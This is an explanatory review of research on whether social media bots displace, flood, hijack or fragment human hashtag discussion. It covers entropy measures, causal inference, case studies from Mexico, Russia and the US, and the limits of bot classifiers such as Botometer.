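# Do Social Bots Shift Discussion Between Hashtags? The Evidence and the Tests for Causal Influence

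## Social bots, hashtags and what counts as a shift in discussion

A social bot is a social media account, run wholly or partly by software, that posts, replies, follows other accounts and shares their posts as an ordinary user would. Political campaigns, companies and suspected state operations have used bots to post hashtags in bulk, usually to make a cause look more popular than it is. Researchers have counted and classified these accounts since the early 2010s, mostly on Twitter (now X), but their effect on other users' discussion is harder to establish. Other users might take up a hashtag that bots push, drop another hashtag in its favour, or split one discussion into several. They might also not respond at all. A raw count of posts can look much the same in all of these cases.

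### What a social bot is

In *The Rise of Social Bots*, Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014) described a social bot as a program that posts by itself and interacts with people on social media, imitating their behaviour and possibly trying to change it. They included programs meant to be harmless, such as news feeds and automatic customer service, and pointed out that such programs can still do damage. After the Boston Marathon bombing, bots reposted false accusations because they didn't check the facts.

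Researchers disagree about which accounts count as social bots. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) reserves the word "social" for bots that imitate human users, which would leave out a feed that openly republishes headlines. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) separates an older, narrower sense (automated accounts with a fabricated identity that infiltrate networks of real users) from the looser one that social scientists now use. Researchers also differ on how automated an account must be. *Social Bots* (2017) includes accounts that a person partly steers, while *Exploring social bots* (2024) finds agreement that a bot has some automation but no clear threshold at which a partly automated account counts as a bot.

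If a campaign volunteer uses software to schedule forty posts a day, those posts count as human activity under some definitions and as bot activity under others. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) review research on mixed groups of people and software in *Human-machine social systems*. They give estimates that 9 to 15% of Twitter users are bots, but consider detection inherently limited because bots overlap with hacked accounts and with accounts that people manage. Findings about how bots and humans use hashtags therefore depend on how the researchers labelled the accounts.

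### What a hashtag does, and how bot posts could reach people

A hashtag is a word or phrase after a # sign. X's *How to use hashtags* describes it as a way to index posts by topic. Clicking on a hashtag brings up other posts that contain it, and searching for it may bring them up too. Nobody owns a hashtag, so a bot can add posts to it as easily as a person can, and those posts could reach people who click on or search for it.

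Replies and reposts are the most direct. A reply appears under somebody else's post, so even an account with almost no followers can get views. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University study of a network on X that only posted replies, found that the accounts had a mean of 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake. The whole network had received only 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, yet a typical post got several dozen views. X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026 to curb automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). People seldom engage with bots in return. In the Twitter data that Tsvetkova and colleagues cite, 76% of interactions were between humans, 19% were bots approaching humans and 3% were humans approaching bots.

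Bots can also reach people through search results. Someone who clicks on a hashtag sees the posts X returns for it, whether from bots or humans, although X filters these results for quality and leaves some posts out.

The trending list is a public list of hashtags or phrases whose use is rising unusually fast. According to X's Trends FAQ, the algorithm favours topics that are popular now over those that have been popular for a while, so a hashtag with a large but steady volume may be missing from the list. The number of posts is only one factor in the ranking. By default, X also tailors the list to each user's location, interests and followed accounts, so two people can see different trends at the same time. Clicking on a trend opens its search results. A hashtag that bots have helped onto the list can therefore reach people who follow none of the bots.

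Ranked feeds work differently. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that X published the code behind a new version of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, and X's May 2026 release (X, 2026) describes the steps. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and other posts from across the platform. A model then uses the user's history to predict how likely they are to like, reply to, repost or click on each post, and how likely they are to block, mute or report. A post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, which is negative for blocking, muting and reporting. The score does not include how often a hashtag occurs, so bulk posting should affect this feed only indirectly.

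The feed also complicates research, because users who see bot posts on a subject there are likely to be those the model had already predicted would respond to that subject. Exposure to bots is therefore not random, so a simple comparison of people who saw them with people who did not is biased.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Amplification means raising the count or visibility of a hashtag or post through repeated automated or coordinated activity, and the count can rise without any human involvement. In August 2026 X said that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, some 200 of which had posted about AI data centres and electricity (Axios, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, 2026). Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, searched data from suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible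 in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with zero engagement (Stan, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, 2026). "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. The search covered only one hashtag, so it doesn't show how the other accounts fared, but that hashtag's count rose and apparently nobody responded.

New human posts are a different outcome, in which people post in the hashtag when they would otherwise have posted less or not at all. These posts add to the discussion without taking any from other hashtags.

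Displacement is the stronger claim that human posts or attention move from one hashtag to another, so a gain for one comes with a loss for the other. Posts are easier to measure than attention, because someone who stops reading a hashtag leaves no public trace.

Fragmentation means that one discussion breaks into smaller ones. It can show up in how posts spread over hashtags or in weakening ties between users, as when two camps keep using the same hashtag but stop replying to each other. Hashtag counts can't detect the second form.

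A common summary of how posts spread over hashtags is hashtag entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each hashtag's share of posts, and the sum runs over all hashtags. H is 0 bits when every post uses the same hashtag. It reaches its maximum, log₂ n bits, when n hashtags have equal shares, so two hashtags can give at most 1 bit. If posts often carry several hashtags, p is better defined as each hashtag's share of all hashtag uses.

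Suppose humans post 9,000 times in hashtag A and 1,000 times in hashtag B. B's share is 10%, and the entropy is H = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits. If bots then add 4,000 posts to B, its share rises to 5,000/14,000, or 36%, and H doubles to 0.94 bits. An analyst who looked only at these figures might report that attention had moved from A to B, or that the discussion had become more divided, even though the human posts had not changed. Without bots, the share and entropy would have been the same if about 2,570 human posts had switched from A to B.

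The direction of the change is also unreliable. With 8,000 bot posts, the two hashtags tie and H peaks at 1 bit, but with 40,000 it falls to 0.68, as though people were converging on a single topic. Studies must therefore measure outcomes on human posts only. A human's repost of a bot's message counts because a person made it, but the bot's own message does not.

The table extends the example. In every row after the first, bots have added 4,000 posts to B, and only the humans' behaviour differs.

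| Situation | Human posts in A | Human posts in B | Human posts in four new hashtags | H, all posts | H, human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bots | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Larger count only | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| New human posts | 9,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Displacement | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Fragmentation | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.15 | 2.16 |

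Entropy computed on all posts barely differs across the three middle rows. Entropy computed on human posts is different in the case where nothing happened, but it is nearly the same for new posts and for displacement. Only the count for A differs clearly between those two. A study that reports only entropy, even for human posts, has therefore not shown displacement.

Some researchers reduce the weight of heavy posters by counting people instead of posts. *Synchronization between media followers and political supporters during an election process* (Perrier, Hernández and colleagues, 2025), a study of Twitter during the 2022 French presidential campaign, defines p as the number of different users of a hashtag in a week divided by the number of different user-hashtag pairs. If every human in the example posts once and the 4,000 bot posts come from 40 accounts, this measure gives 10.4% for B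 and 0.48 for H, close to the true values. If the bot posts come from 4,000 accounts posting once each, the measure corrects nothing. This second case is plausible, because the accounts that Linvill found had posted only two or three times each before X suspended them.

Hashtags also don't correspond exactly to topics. When people switch to a different spelling of a hashtag, the entropy rises although the subject stays the same. Perrier and colleagues addressed this by linking hashtags that users put in the same post and treating closely linked clusters as topics. The entropy of topics was generally less sensitive to events than the entropy of hashtags, and the results also varied with how much past data the clustering used.

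### The causal question and its rivals

Suppose a researcher correctly separates bots from humans and finds that human posts in hashtag A fell from 9,000 to 8,000 while those in hashtag B rose from 1,000 to 2,000. This does not show that bots moved anyone, because the bots' effect depends on a counterfactual, which is what the same humans would have posted over the same period without them. If Y_B(1) is the number of human posts in B with the bots active and Y_B(0) the number without them, the effect on B is Y_B(1) − Y_B(0). Displacement from A to B requires a positive effect on B and a negative effect on A, with people who would have posted in A posting in B instead. The researcher can observe only what happened with the bots active. Hashtags fade by themselves, and if A would have dropped to 8,000 anyway, the bots' effect on it is zero.

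Three other things can produce the same pattern, and the most familiar is a common event. News is often a confounder, meaning that it affects both bots and humans and so imitates influence. Perrier and colleagues saw hashtag entropy drop suddenly, as users concentrated on fewer hashtags, when the war in Ukraine began and when journalists published the Pandora Papers, a leak about offshore accounts. Bots that posted about the war in the same week would have seemed to lead a large shift in attention. Subtracting the platform-wide trend does not fully solve the problem, because an event may affect groups unequally. For example, the vocabulary of supporters of the far-right candidate Éric Zemmour hardly changed when the war began.

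Homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, can look like influence. Suppose 20% of the users who saw bot posts in hashtag B later use B themselves, compared with 5% of those who did not. The bots may have persuaded some of them. But people already interested in B's subject are more likely to follow accounts that discuss it and to see posts about it, including the bots' posts, so perhaps 20% of the exposed users would have used B anyway.

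Bots may also follow humans. Ferrara and colleagues described bots that look for popular discussions, pick out the relevant keywords and join in with suitable material. In that case the human discussion causes the bot activity, but daily counts can show both rising together. Even more finely timed data may not reveal the direction of influence, because software can react to a news story within seconds while people may take an hour, so bots can come first without having influenced anyone.

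The data-centre posts illustrate how these explanations combine. Several linked to local coverage of a capacity auction, held by the US grid operator PJM, that had cleared at its price cap, and people worried about their bills could react to the same news. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a similar set of probably inauthentic accounts on X, which posted ChatGPT-generated material under #capacityauction and #datacenters alongside links to genuine news stories. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta argued that China had not created American opposition to data centres but was exploiting it, as foreign influence operations usually do. If that is right, a correlation between bot posts and human anger about data centres would mostly reflect existing anger.

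Nobody can observe the same discussion without the bots, so researchers need a substitute, and the kinds of study differ mainly in which substitute they use. Case studies of campaigns document what the bots did and often have no substitute, or only the state of the hashtag beforehand. Time-series studies use a forecast, testing whether past human and bot activity together predict human activity better than past human activity alone. Other studies compare users or communities that encountered many bots with similar ones that encountered few, which works only as far as the two groups are alike. Natural experiments use real events that changed exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as fake activity that put a hashtag on the trending list. In field experiments, researchers run the bots themselves and can randomly choose who encounters them. Simulations run the same artificial population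 with and without bots, but the results depend on the rules the modeller gave the simulated humans.

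## Documented campaigns: decoy, flooded and hijacked hashtags

Much of the case that bots move discussion between hashtags comes from a few campaigns that journalists and researchers documented at the time or soon after. Three tactics recur. A decoy is a near-copy of a popular hashtag, often misspelled, that can draw posts away from it. Flooding means filling a hashtag with irrelevant posts so that its real discussion is hard to find. Hijacking means using a hashtag to carry a message opposed or unrelated to its original purpose. Any of these could drive human users out of a hashtag, but most of the evidence covers what the accounts posted and whether the hashtag trended, and very little covers where human users went.

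### Decoys: the misspelled copies of #FamiliesBelongTogether

In June and July 2018, activists used #FamiliesBelongTogether to protest against the US government's separation of migrant children from their parents. Versions with a letter missing, such as #FamiliesBelongTogther and #FamilesBelongTogether, also became unusually popular. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *From Russia, with hashtags?*, a misspelled version was the top trending term in some parts of the United States, and Twitter suggested it to people as they typed. Two senators, a congresswoman, the actress Rose McGowan, the American Civil Liberties Union and the campaign group MoveOn all unknowingly posted misspelled versions.

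Data scientists told the newspaper that this was a deliberate, automated campaign. The main evidence came from Hamilton 68, a dashboard that monitored 600 Twitter accounts its operators considered pro-Kremlin. Tim Chambers, a social media consultant, pointed out that #FamilesBelongTogether was the third most-tweeted hashtag among those accounts on 30 June and 1 July, the weekend thousands of people marched against the government's immigration policies.

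This ranking is weak evidence that bots spread the decoys. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which ran the dashboard, described the accounts as "known and suspected" Russian-linked ones. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that Bret Schafer of the Alliance said the vast majority were not bots. The ranking also doesn't show how many posts the accounts made or whether they started the misspelling. They may just have reposted real activists who had mistyped the hashtag.

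The experts the newspaper interviewed disagreed about the effect. Onur Varol, then at Northeastern University, who co-wrote *The Rise of Social Bots*, said that if such accounts are active enough, "they are changing the conversation from one hashtag to another." Kris Shaffer, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm New Knowledge, thought the decoys alone would do little to divide immigration activists. Shaffer described some of these operations as "digital reconnaissance", in which the operators test techniques to learn their effects.

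Varol and Shaffer could both be right. When a senator misspells the hashtag by mistake, a post meant for the original goes into the decoy. This is displacement in the strict sense, and it is unusually easy to recognise because the senator's intention is obvious. But the loss is small, because the senator's followers can still see the post in their feeds and only people who search for or click on the correct spelling will miss it. The senator has not changed the subject or joined a different group of activists.

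The article doesn't count how many human posts used each spelling, so the size of the displacement is unknown. Some people would have mistyped a 22-letter hashtag anyway. If 1% of human posts contained the typo before Twitter began suggesting it and 6% did afterwards, the rise of five percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of the share that the decoy displaced. Comparing cities where the misspelling trended with cities where it did not would give a better estimate. So far, the record shows that decoys trended in some places and that several prominent people fell for them.

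### Flooding: #YaMeCanse and its numbered successors

In September 2014, 43 trainee teachers from a college in Ayotzinapa, Mexico, disappeared after police stopped their bus. On 7 November the attorney general, Jesús Murillo Karam, ended a press conference about the case by saying "Ya me cansé" ("I am tired"), and Mexicans turned the phrase into a protest hashtag within minutes. *On the influence of social bots in online protests* (Suárez-Serrato, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) reports over 2 million tweets in the following month, peaking at 500,000 on 21 November. The BBC's *'I am tired'* put the month's total at more than 4 million mentions.

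Users then complained that accounts were flooding the hashtag by tweeting it repeatedly, which made it hard for people to find each other. They switched to #YaMeCanse2, then to #YaMeCanse3 when the suspected spam accounts followed, and kept switching, with strong use through #YaMeCanse25. #YaMeCanse2 had passed 900,000 mentions and was Mexico's top trend when the BBC reported on it. Of the documented cases, this one comes closest to bots making people change hashtags.

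Suárez-Serrato and colleagues investigated whether bots had interfered, using 152,757 tweets that activists had collected from the first five hashtags in November and December 2014. They ran the accounts through BotOrNot, a classifier later renamed Botometer, which gives each account separate bot scores for different kinds of evidence, such as the timing of its posts, its contacts or its language. The language-based scores were of little use because the developers had trained them on English. The table shows how many accounts scored above 0.65 on timing, and how many Twitter had deleted before the researchers could score them.

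| Hashtag | Period of strongest use, 2014 | Accounts in sample | Likely bots, by timing score | Deleted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #YaMeCanse | 7 November to 14 December | 14,756 | 610 (4.1%) | 2,084 (14.1%) |
| #YaMeCanse2 | 1 to 16 December | 1,605 | 79 (4.9%) | 235 (14.6%) |
| #YaMeCanse3 | 8 to 16 December | 8,831 | 394 (4.5%) | 1,203 (13.6%) |
| #YaMeCanse4 | 9 to 16 December | 2,530 | 130 (5.1%) | 259 (10.2%) |
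| #YaMeCanse5 | not charted | 437 | 24 (5.5%) | 51 (11.7%) |

The researchers consider their bot counts lower bounds, because many of the deleted accounts were probably bots. However, the share of likely bots hardly varies between hashtags. This would happen if the spam accounts followed the protesters from each hashtag to the next, but also if the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of Mexican accounts in any discussion. Scores for the users of an unrelated Mexican hashtag would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

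Counts of accounts are also a poor measure of flooding, which depends on the number of posts. If the 610 likely bots in #YaMeCanse each tweeted 100 times a day and the other 14,146 accounts each tweeted twice, the bots would produce 61,000 tweets a day and everyone else about 28,000. If the bots each tweeted only five times a day, most users would barely notice them.

The data also don't show whether the same people moved between hashtags. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues report 28,159 unique accounts, which is exactly the sum of the five samples. Either no account in the data used two of the hashtags, which would be odd if users were moving from one to the next, or the total counts some accounts more than once. The bot scores also come from different periods. Those for #YaMeCanse are from accounts that used it between 26 and 30 November, before #YaMeCanse2 took off, and those for #YaMeCanse3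 are from accounts active between 11 and 13 December. A study of displacement would have to follow the same human accounts through the whole period. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues write in their abstract that bots "played a critical role in disrupting online communication", but they left the search for causal links between bot volume and shifts between hashtags to future work.

People might have moved for other reasons. Remezcla's *Was the #YaMeCansé Hashtag Hijacked By EPN Twitter Bots?* reported that the hashtag trended in Mexico for 26 days in a row and then vanished from the trending list, even though people had used it in more than 100,000 tweets in the first days of December. The Mexican site Sopitas suspected that bots had made the hashtag look like spam to Twitter. That is possible, but the list favours newer topics, so a hashtag can also drop off after 26 days without interference.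 #YaMeCanse2 was new, so it had a good chance of trending whether or not bots had interfered with the original.

The protest was also well organised. The BBC described a team of professionals from advertising, television, film and radio who monitored the hashtag's rise and fall, and it quoted a tweet claiming that #YaMeCanse "was censored". People may therefore have moved because spam had made the old hashtag unusable, because it had stopped trending, or because other users told them that the government had suppressed it. Bots could have contributed to all three, and daily volumes can't distinguish between them.

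The users who moved from #YaMeCanse to its successors kept discussing the same subject. If an analyst grouped hashtags into topics, as Perrier and colleagues did for the French election, these hashtags would probably count as one topic and there would be no displacement between topics. It is more plausible that the discussion fragmented. Between 9 and 14 December the first four hashtags were all in strong use, so someone who followed only one would have missed much of the discussion. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues hoped to test whether increases in bot activity make users lose track of a conversation in this way.

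Another case from Mexico suggests that flooding can fail. On 26 September 2015, the first anniversary of the disappearances, protesters organised under #DiaDeLaIndignacion ("Day of Indignation"). Motherboard's *The Protest Mexico's Pro-Government Twitter Bots Couldn't Silence* reported that heavy spam in the hashtag hindered real users far less than in earlier months. Bots also promoted a cheerful rival, #HoyPintaPara ("Today is good for"), which drew only about a third as many tweets. Some of those tweets, perhaps most, came from the bots, so the rival presumably drew even less human discussion away from the protest hashtag. Motherboard's comparison with earlier months is an impression, though, and the article gives no count of real users.

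Flooding can also do harm even if nobody leaves the hashtag. VICE's *How Mexican Twitter Bots Shut Down Dissent* reports that, towards the end of a large protest in Mexico City in December 2014, a user posted a map of an area full of police to #RompeElMiedo ("Break the Fear"), a hashtag that journalists and activists use to document abuses at protests. According to Erin Gallagher, who researched the Mexican bots, spam filled the hashtag 20 to 30 minutes later. A protester looking for a safe way out would have had to search through the spam for the map, and counts of human posts would not show whether they found it.

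### Flooding and distraction in Russia and China

*Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (Thomas, Grier and Paxson, 2012) examines what people searching a flooded hashtag would have seen. After Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011, an unknown attacker used 25,860 fraudulent accounts to send 440,793 tweets to 20 election-related hashtags, peaking at 1,846 tweets a minute. Login locations were good evidence that the accounts did not belong to ordinary Russian users. About 56% of logins by legitimate users who discussed the election came from Russia, compared with 1% of logins by the spam accounts.

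Twitter offered one search that listed the newest tweets first and another that ranked them by relevance. Across 1.1 million queries made during the attack, Thomas and colleagues found that relevance-ranked search returned 53% fewer bot tweets than chronological search. Among the five most recent relevance results, the reduction was 64%. The raw volume of a flood can therefore greatly overstate how much of it people see. But ranking by relevance was not a reliable defence. In Mexico three years later, empty posts still filled the top search results for #YaMeCanse, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The Russian figures measure only what searches returned, so they don't show whether people who saw the spam stopped using the hashtags.

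Some campaigns try to distract people instead of drowning out a particular hashtag. *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media* examines the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election. Its left-leaning accounts posted large volumes of entertainment and turned away from politics late in the campaign, while its conservative accounts posted more about politics. The study suggests that apolitical content might be a way to lower one group's attention to politics while raising another's. The evidence is a timeline of the accounts' posts, which doesn't show whether their followers lost interest in politics. The accounts are better described as trolls than bots, since people ran many of them by hand.

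The idea of distraction as censorship owes much to research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts on how the Chinese government fabricates social media posts. Roberts also co-wrote the #YaMeCanse study, which treats bots that distract users from a conversation as a possible form of censorship. *Who Do You Think You're Fooling* considers the same idea for the Internet Research Agency's less studied campaign in Russian. That campaign included almost 4.9 million tweets and peaked just after Russia annexed Crimea and the United States and European Union imposed sanctions. The timing fits an attempt to distract Russians from the news, but it would also fit an attempt to argue about the news, so the content of the tweets matters as much as their number.

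In China, the platform itself can change how prominent a hashtag is. *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site* (2022) tracked hashtags on a site's list of top searches and found anomalies, such as hashtags that stayed fixed at certain ranks, that probably came from the company's intervention. Hashtags about international politics were over-represented at three of the four fixed ranks. If a company pins a hashtag to the list, humans and bots may both start using it, and an analyst who didn't know about the intervention could wrongly conclude that the bots caused the humans to post.

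More recent flooding doesn't always use hashtags. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), a joint report with the research group OpenMinds, analysed 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments in Telegram channels between January 2024 and April 2025, targeting people in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. The Mexican protesters escaped flooding by adding a number to their hashtag, but readers of a Telegram channel would have to leave it or stop reading the comments, and neither would show up in hashtag counts.

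### Hijacking: #IStandWithPutin

With hijacked hashtags, the question is whether the hijackers gain attention that the original users lose. If people have a fixed amount of attention to give a hashtag, the contest is zero-sum, and the original users lose one repost for every repost the hijackers gain.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying hashtag hijacking in the public opinion game*, found that the dynamics of tweets in hashtag hijacking were sometimes zero-sum and sometimes variable-sum, where both sides could gain or lose together. Competition and cooperation coexisted in interactions such as reposts and replies. They also found that social bots tended to act first in hijacked contexts and to respond in non-hijacked ones.

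*Hijacking Pro-Putin Hashtags at the Start of Russia’s Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a July 2024 talk by Wujiong Ren, the second author, which probably presented an earlier version of the same work. Ren analysed some 326,000 English-language tweets with the hashtag #IStandWithPutin over three weeks. An AI system classified 22% of them, about 72,000, as hijacking by pro-Ukrainian users trying to subvert the hashtag. The hijackers arrived after the hashtag had become widely visible, and the pro-Putin accounts did not become less active in response. Attention was split about equally between hijacking and other tweets. Ren concluded that hijacking was not zero-sum, because it drew further attention to the hashtag's original message. The published paper, however, reports zero-sum dynamics in some cases.

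Ren's talk and the paper also differ on bots. In the talk, Botometer scores showed no notable difference between hijacking and other tweets, while in the paper, bots have a distinct role as initiators. These findings are compatible because two groups of tweets can have the same average bot score even if the bots in one group post earlier. However, posting earlier is not enough to show influence.

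The main weakness of the zero-sum test is that nobody knows how active the pro-Putin accounts would have been without the hijackers. Their activity might have grown faster, in which case the hijackers slowed its growth, or it might have faded, in which case the hijackers kept the hashtag in use. The test also covers competition within only one hashtag, so it does not show whether the pro-Ukrainian users came from elsewhere, such as #IStandWithUkraine.

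Bots may even have attracted human opponents in this case. DFRLab's *IStandWithPutin hashtag trends amid dubious amplification efforts* (2022) reported that the hashtag trended in several regions in the week of 28 February 2022, and that its origin and spread suggested artificial support. Bin Zia, Ul Haq and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Twitter Discourse on the War Between Russia and Ukraine*, collected 260,138 tweets with the hashtag from 21 February to 10 March 2022. They too saw pro-Ukrainian users hijacking pro-Russian hashtags to criticise Putin. About 7.5% of the accounts that used #IStandWithPutin or #IStandWithRussia had joined Twitter that year, against 4% for #IStandWithUkraine. Bin Zia and colleagues suspected coordinated accounts but acknowledged that real people may have joined to follow the war.

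If suspicious accounts helped the hashtag trend, and people who saw it on the trending list posted against it, the accounts increased human activity in the hashtag, but that activity opposed their message. Testing this would require knowing how many of the hijackers found the hashtag through the trending list. The University of Adelaide's *Bots manipulate public opinion in Russia-Ukraine conflict* (2022) describes research that instead estimated the flow of information between bots and humans in the wider war discussion.

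### How often people repost bots

Reposts are a more direct measure of human response to bots than the size of a hashtag, because a person has to see a bot's message before reposting it. An early study of the 2016 US election by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara found that bots were as effective as humans at attracting reposts from humans. Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018) summarise that result in *#DEBATENIGHT* but object that repost counts don't measure how important an account is in spreading a message further.

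Rizoiu and colleagues analysed 6.5 million tweets that 1.45 million users posted in the two hours around the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Twitter attributes every repost to the original author, so if A posts a message, B reposts it and C then reposts it, nobody can tell whether C found it through A or B. The researchers estimated the probability that the j-th tweet in a chain came through the i-th as

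p_ij = m_i e^(−r(t_j − t_i)) / Σ_k m_k e^(−r(t_j − t_k))

Here m_i is the number of followers of the i-th tweet's author, t is the time of each tweet, r sets how quickly a tweet's weight falls as it ages, and the sum runs over all earlier tweets in the chain. If A has 100 followers, B has 300 and they tweeted at almost the same time, the model gives a 25% chance that C found the message through A and a 75% chance that C found it through B. An account's influence is the expected amount of later reposting that passes through its tweets, over all possible paths.

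By this measure the average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human. Bots had ten times as many followers as humans on average, but their median was lower, at 190 against 253. Rizoiu and colleagues conclude that a few bots have a large following and that "most are simply ignored". Because the formula uses follower counts, those few accounts raise the bots' average partly through the way influence is defined, and some of them may be organisations that the classifier mistook for bots. The comparison covers only accounts with bot scores of at least 0.6 or at most 0.2, which leaves out the large group in between. The chains also include reposts by bots, so the measure isn't limited to human responses.

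*Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025) analysed more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics from August 2018 to June 2022. Bots mostly reposted and replied, and original tweets usually made up 5 to 10% of their activity. Among accounts with bot scores of 0.9 or more, the share of replies rose from about 25% to nearly 80% after the 2018 election. Bal and Pacheco describe bots as amplifiers of narrow agendas, but their figures cover what the bots posted, not how often people reposted it. They also removed hashtags from the text before comparing the topics bots and humans discussed, so the topic results can't show movement between hashtags.

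*Bots, Elections, and Controversies* (Pacheco, 2023), an earlier paper on the same discussion, reports that "bot engagement" rose between 2018 and 2023 and was higher on days when replies made up a larger share of tweets (r = 0.66). The term means the average bot score across all tweets, which measures how bot-like the tweets' authors were, not how much people engaged with bots.

In Iran's 2021 presidential election, the most reposted accounts looked automated. *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* gives average automation scores of 0.81 and 0.78 for the 1% most reposted accounts in two opposing communities. If the scores are accurate, bots were central to that discussion, although bots may also have done much of the reposting. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* uses a model to estimate bots' impact and finds that it was highest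 on days with politically charged events, when people would be most agitated even without bots.

Two studies of the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017 give the fullest picture of how people responded to bots. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, classified nearly a third of the users as bots. Bots produced 23.6% of all posts and 38.8% of replies. About three quarters of bots' interactions with humans were reposts of the humans' messages. Stella and colleagues then examined a core network of users who had interacted repeatedly, and calculated each user's PageRank, a score that is higher for users with whom other important users interact. The average PageRank of humans was 1.8 times that of bots, but bots directed their activity at the best-connected humans.

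*Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) covers the referendum again, along with the French Yellow Vest protests of late 2018. The study separates out accounts that behaved like bots but were verified by Twitter, such as those of news organisations and journalists, which made up less than 1% of the total. On average, these accounts received far more reposts than unverified bots or ordinary users, but they were so few that together they attracted only a small fraction of all reposts. Unverified bots were slightly more central than ordinary humans, even after controlling for each account's number of followers and the number of reposts it made. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that humans were more central, but González-Bailón and De Domenico measured reposts received across a much larger network, while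 Stella and colleagues used PageRank in the core.

González-Bailón and De Domenico also tested whether bots had made some news outlets more prominent on Twitter than they were on the web. They found no association between the bots' share of the accounts reposting an outlet and how much higher it ranked on Twitter than its web audience would suggest. Outlets reposted by a larger number of bots did rank higher, but they also had more human reposters. The researchers caution that their work doesn't cover hijacked hashtags or attempts to game rankings, where bots "may turn out to be more successful".

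Stella and colleagues compared the hashtags that bots and humans used. Supporters and opponents of independence in the core network shared 4,132 hashtags but combined them differently. Among the supporters, one cluster of hashtags, around #sonunesbesties ("they are beasts"), came only from bots, while both bots and humans contributed to the others. Stella and colleagues cite this cluster as evidence that bots spread inflammatory content, and people may well have read that content. But the cluster is evidence against displacement, because the humans in the core network did not take up its hashtags.

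## How accounts are labelled as bots, and what labelling errors do to the results

Almost every estimate of bots' influence, including those in the previous section, depends on a classifier's labels. The exceptions are experiments where the researchers run the bots. Outsiders can seldom find out who or what controls an account, so it is hard to notice labelling errors, which can produce a false effect or hide a real one.

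### From account features to a label

Botometer, which scored the #YaMeCanse accounts, is the best-known classifier. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes the original version, which Indiana University researchers released in 2014. This version compares accounts with known social bots on more than a thousand features of their profiles, posts and contacts. A simpler classifier can use the profile alone. *A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods* (Antenore, Camacho-Rodríguez and Panizzi, 2021) lists profile features such as tweets per hour since the account opened, followers divided by accounts followed, and the number of digits in the username. It also lists how common the username's letter pairs are, because some operators give their bots random strings as names.

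Botometer's developers explain in *Social Bots* how the early versions turned features into a score. They trained a set of decision trees, each a series of yes/no questions about the features, on accounts that already had labels. The score is the share of trees that classify a new account as a bot, so 70 trees out of 100 give 0.7. Users often took this to mean a 70% chance that the account was a bot, but the chance also depends on how common bots are among the accounts being studied. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

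P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) P(bot) / [P(S | bot) P(bot) + P(S | human) (1 − P(bot))]

Here S is the score and P(bot) is the share of bots in the population. Suppose a score is four times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, an account with that score has an 80% chance of being one. If 15% are bots, the chance is 41%, and if 5% are, it is 17%. Since version 3, Botometer has also reported a "complete automation probability", which applies this rule with P(bot) set to 15%.

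Researchers then choose a threshold to turn the score into a label. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found studies that used thresholds of 0.43 and 0.76, and one that used 0.25 on the complete automation probability. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) uses both 0.5 and 0.65. Researchers have applied another classifier, BotHunter, with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8.

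The estimated share of bots depends on the Botometer score chosen as the threshold. Keller and Klinger, who studied the followers of seven German parties, used a threshold of 0.76 and estimated that the bots' share rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, repeated the analysis in May 2019 on 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once. Botometer classified 51.8% of them as bots at the same threshold, and 67% at 0.5. The threshold can't explain the fivefold increase since 2017, because both studies used 0.76. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave high scores to accounts that had tweeted only once or had long been inactive.

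Botometer's developers advise against using a single arbitrary threshold. They suggest comparing the whole distribution of scores between two groups of accounts, or repeating the analysis at several thresholds. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reject the first suggestion because the distributions differed even between all-human groups. If the users of one hashtag score higher than those of another, the reason may be that the hashtags attract different kinds of people, rather than that one has more bots.

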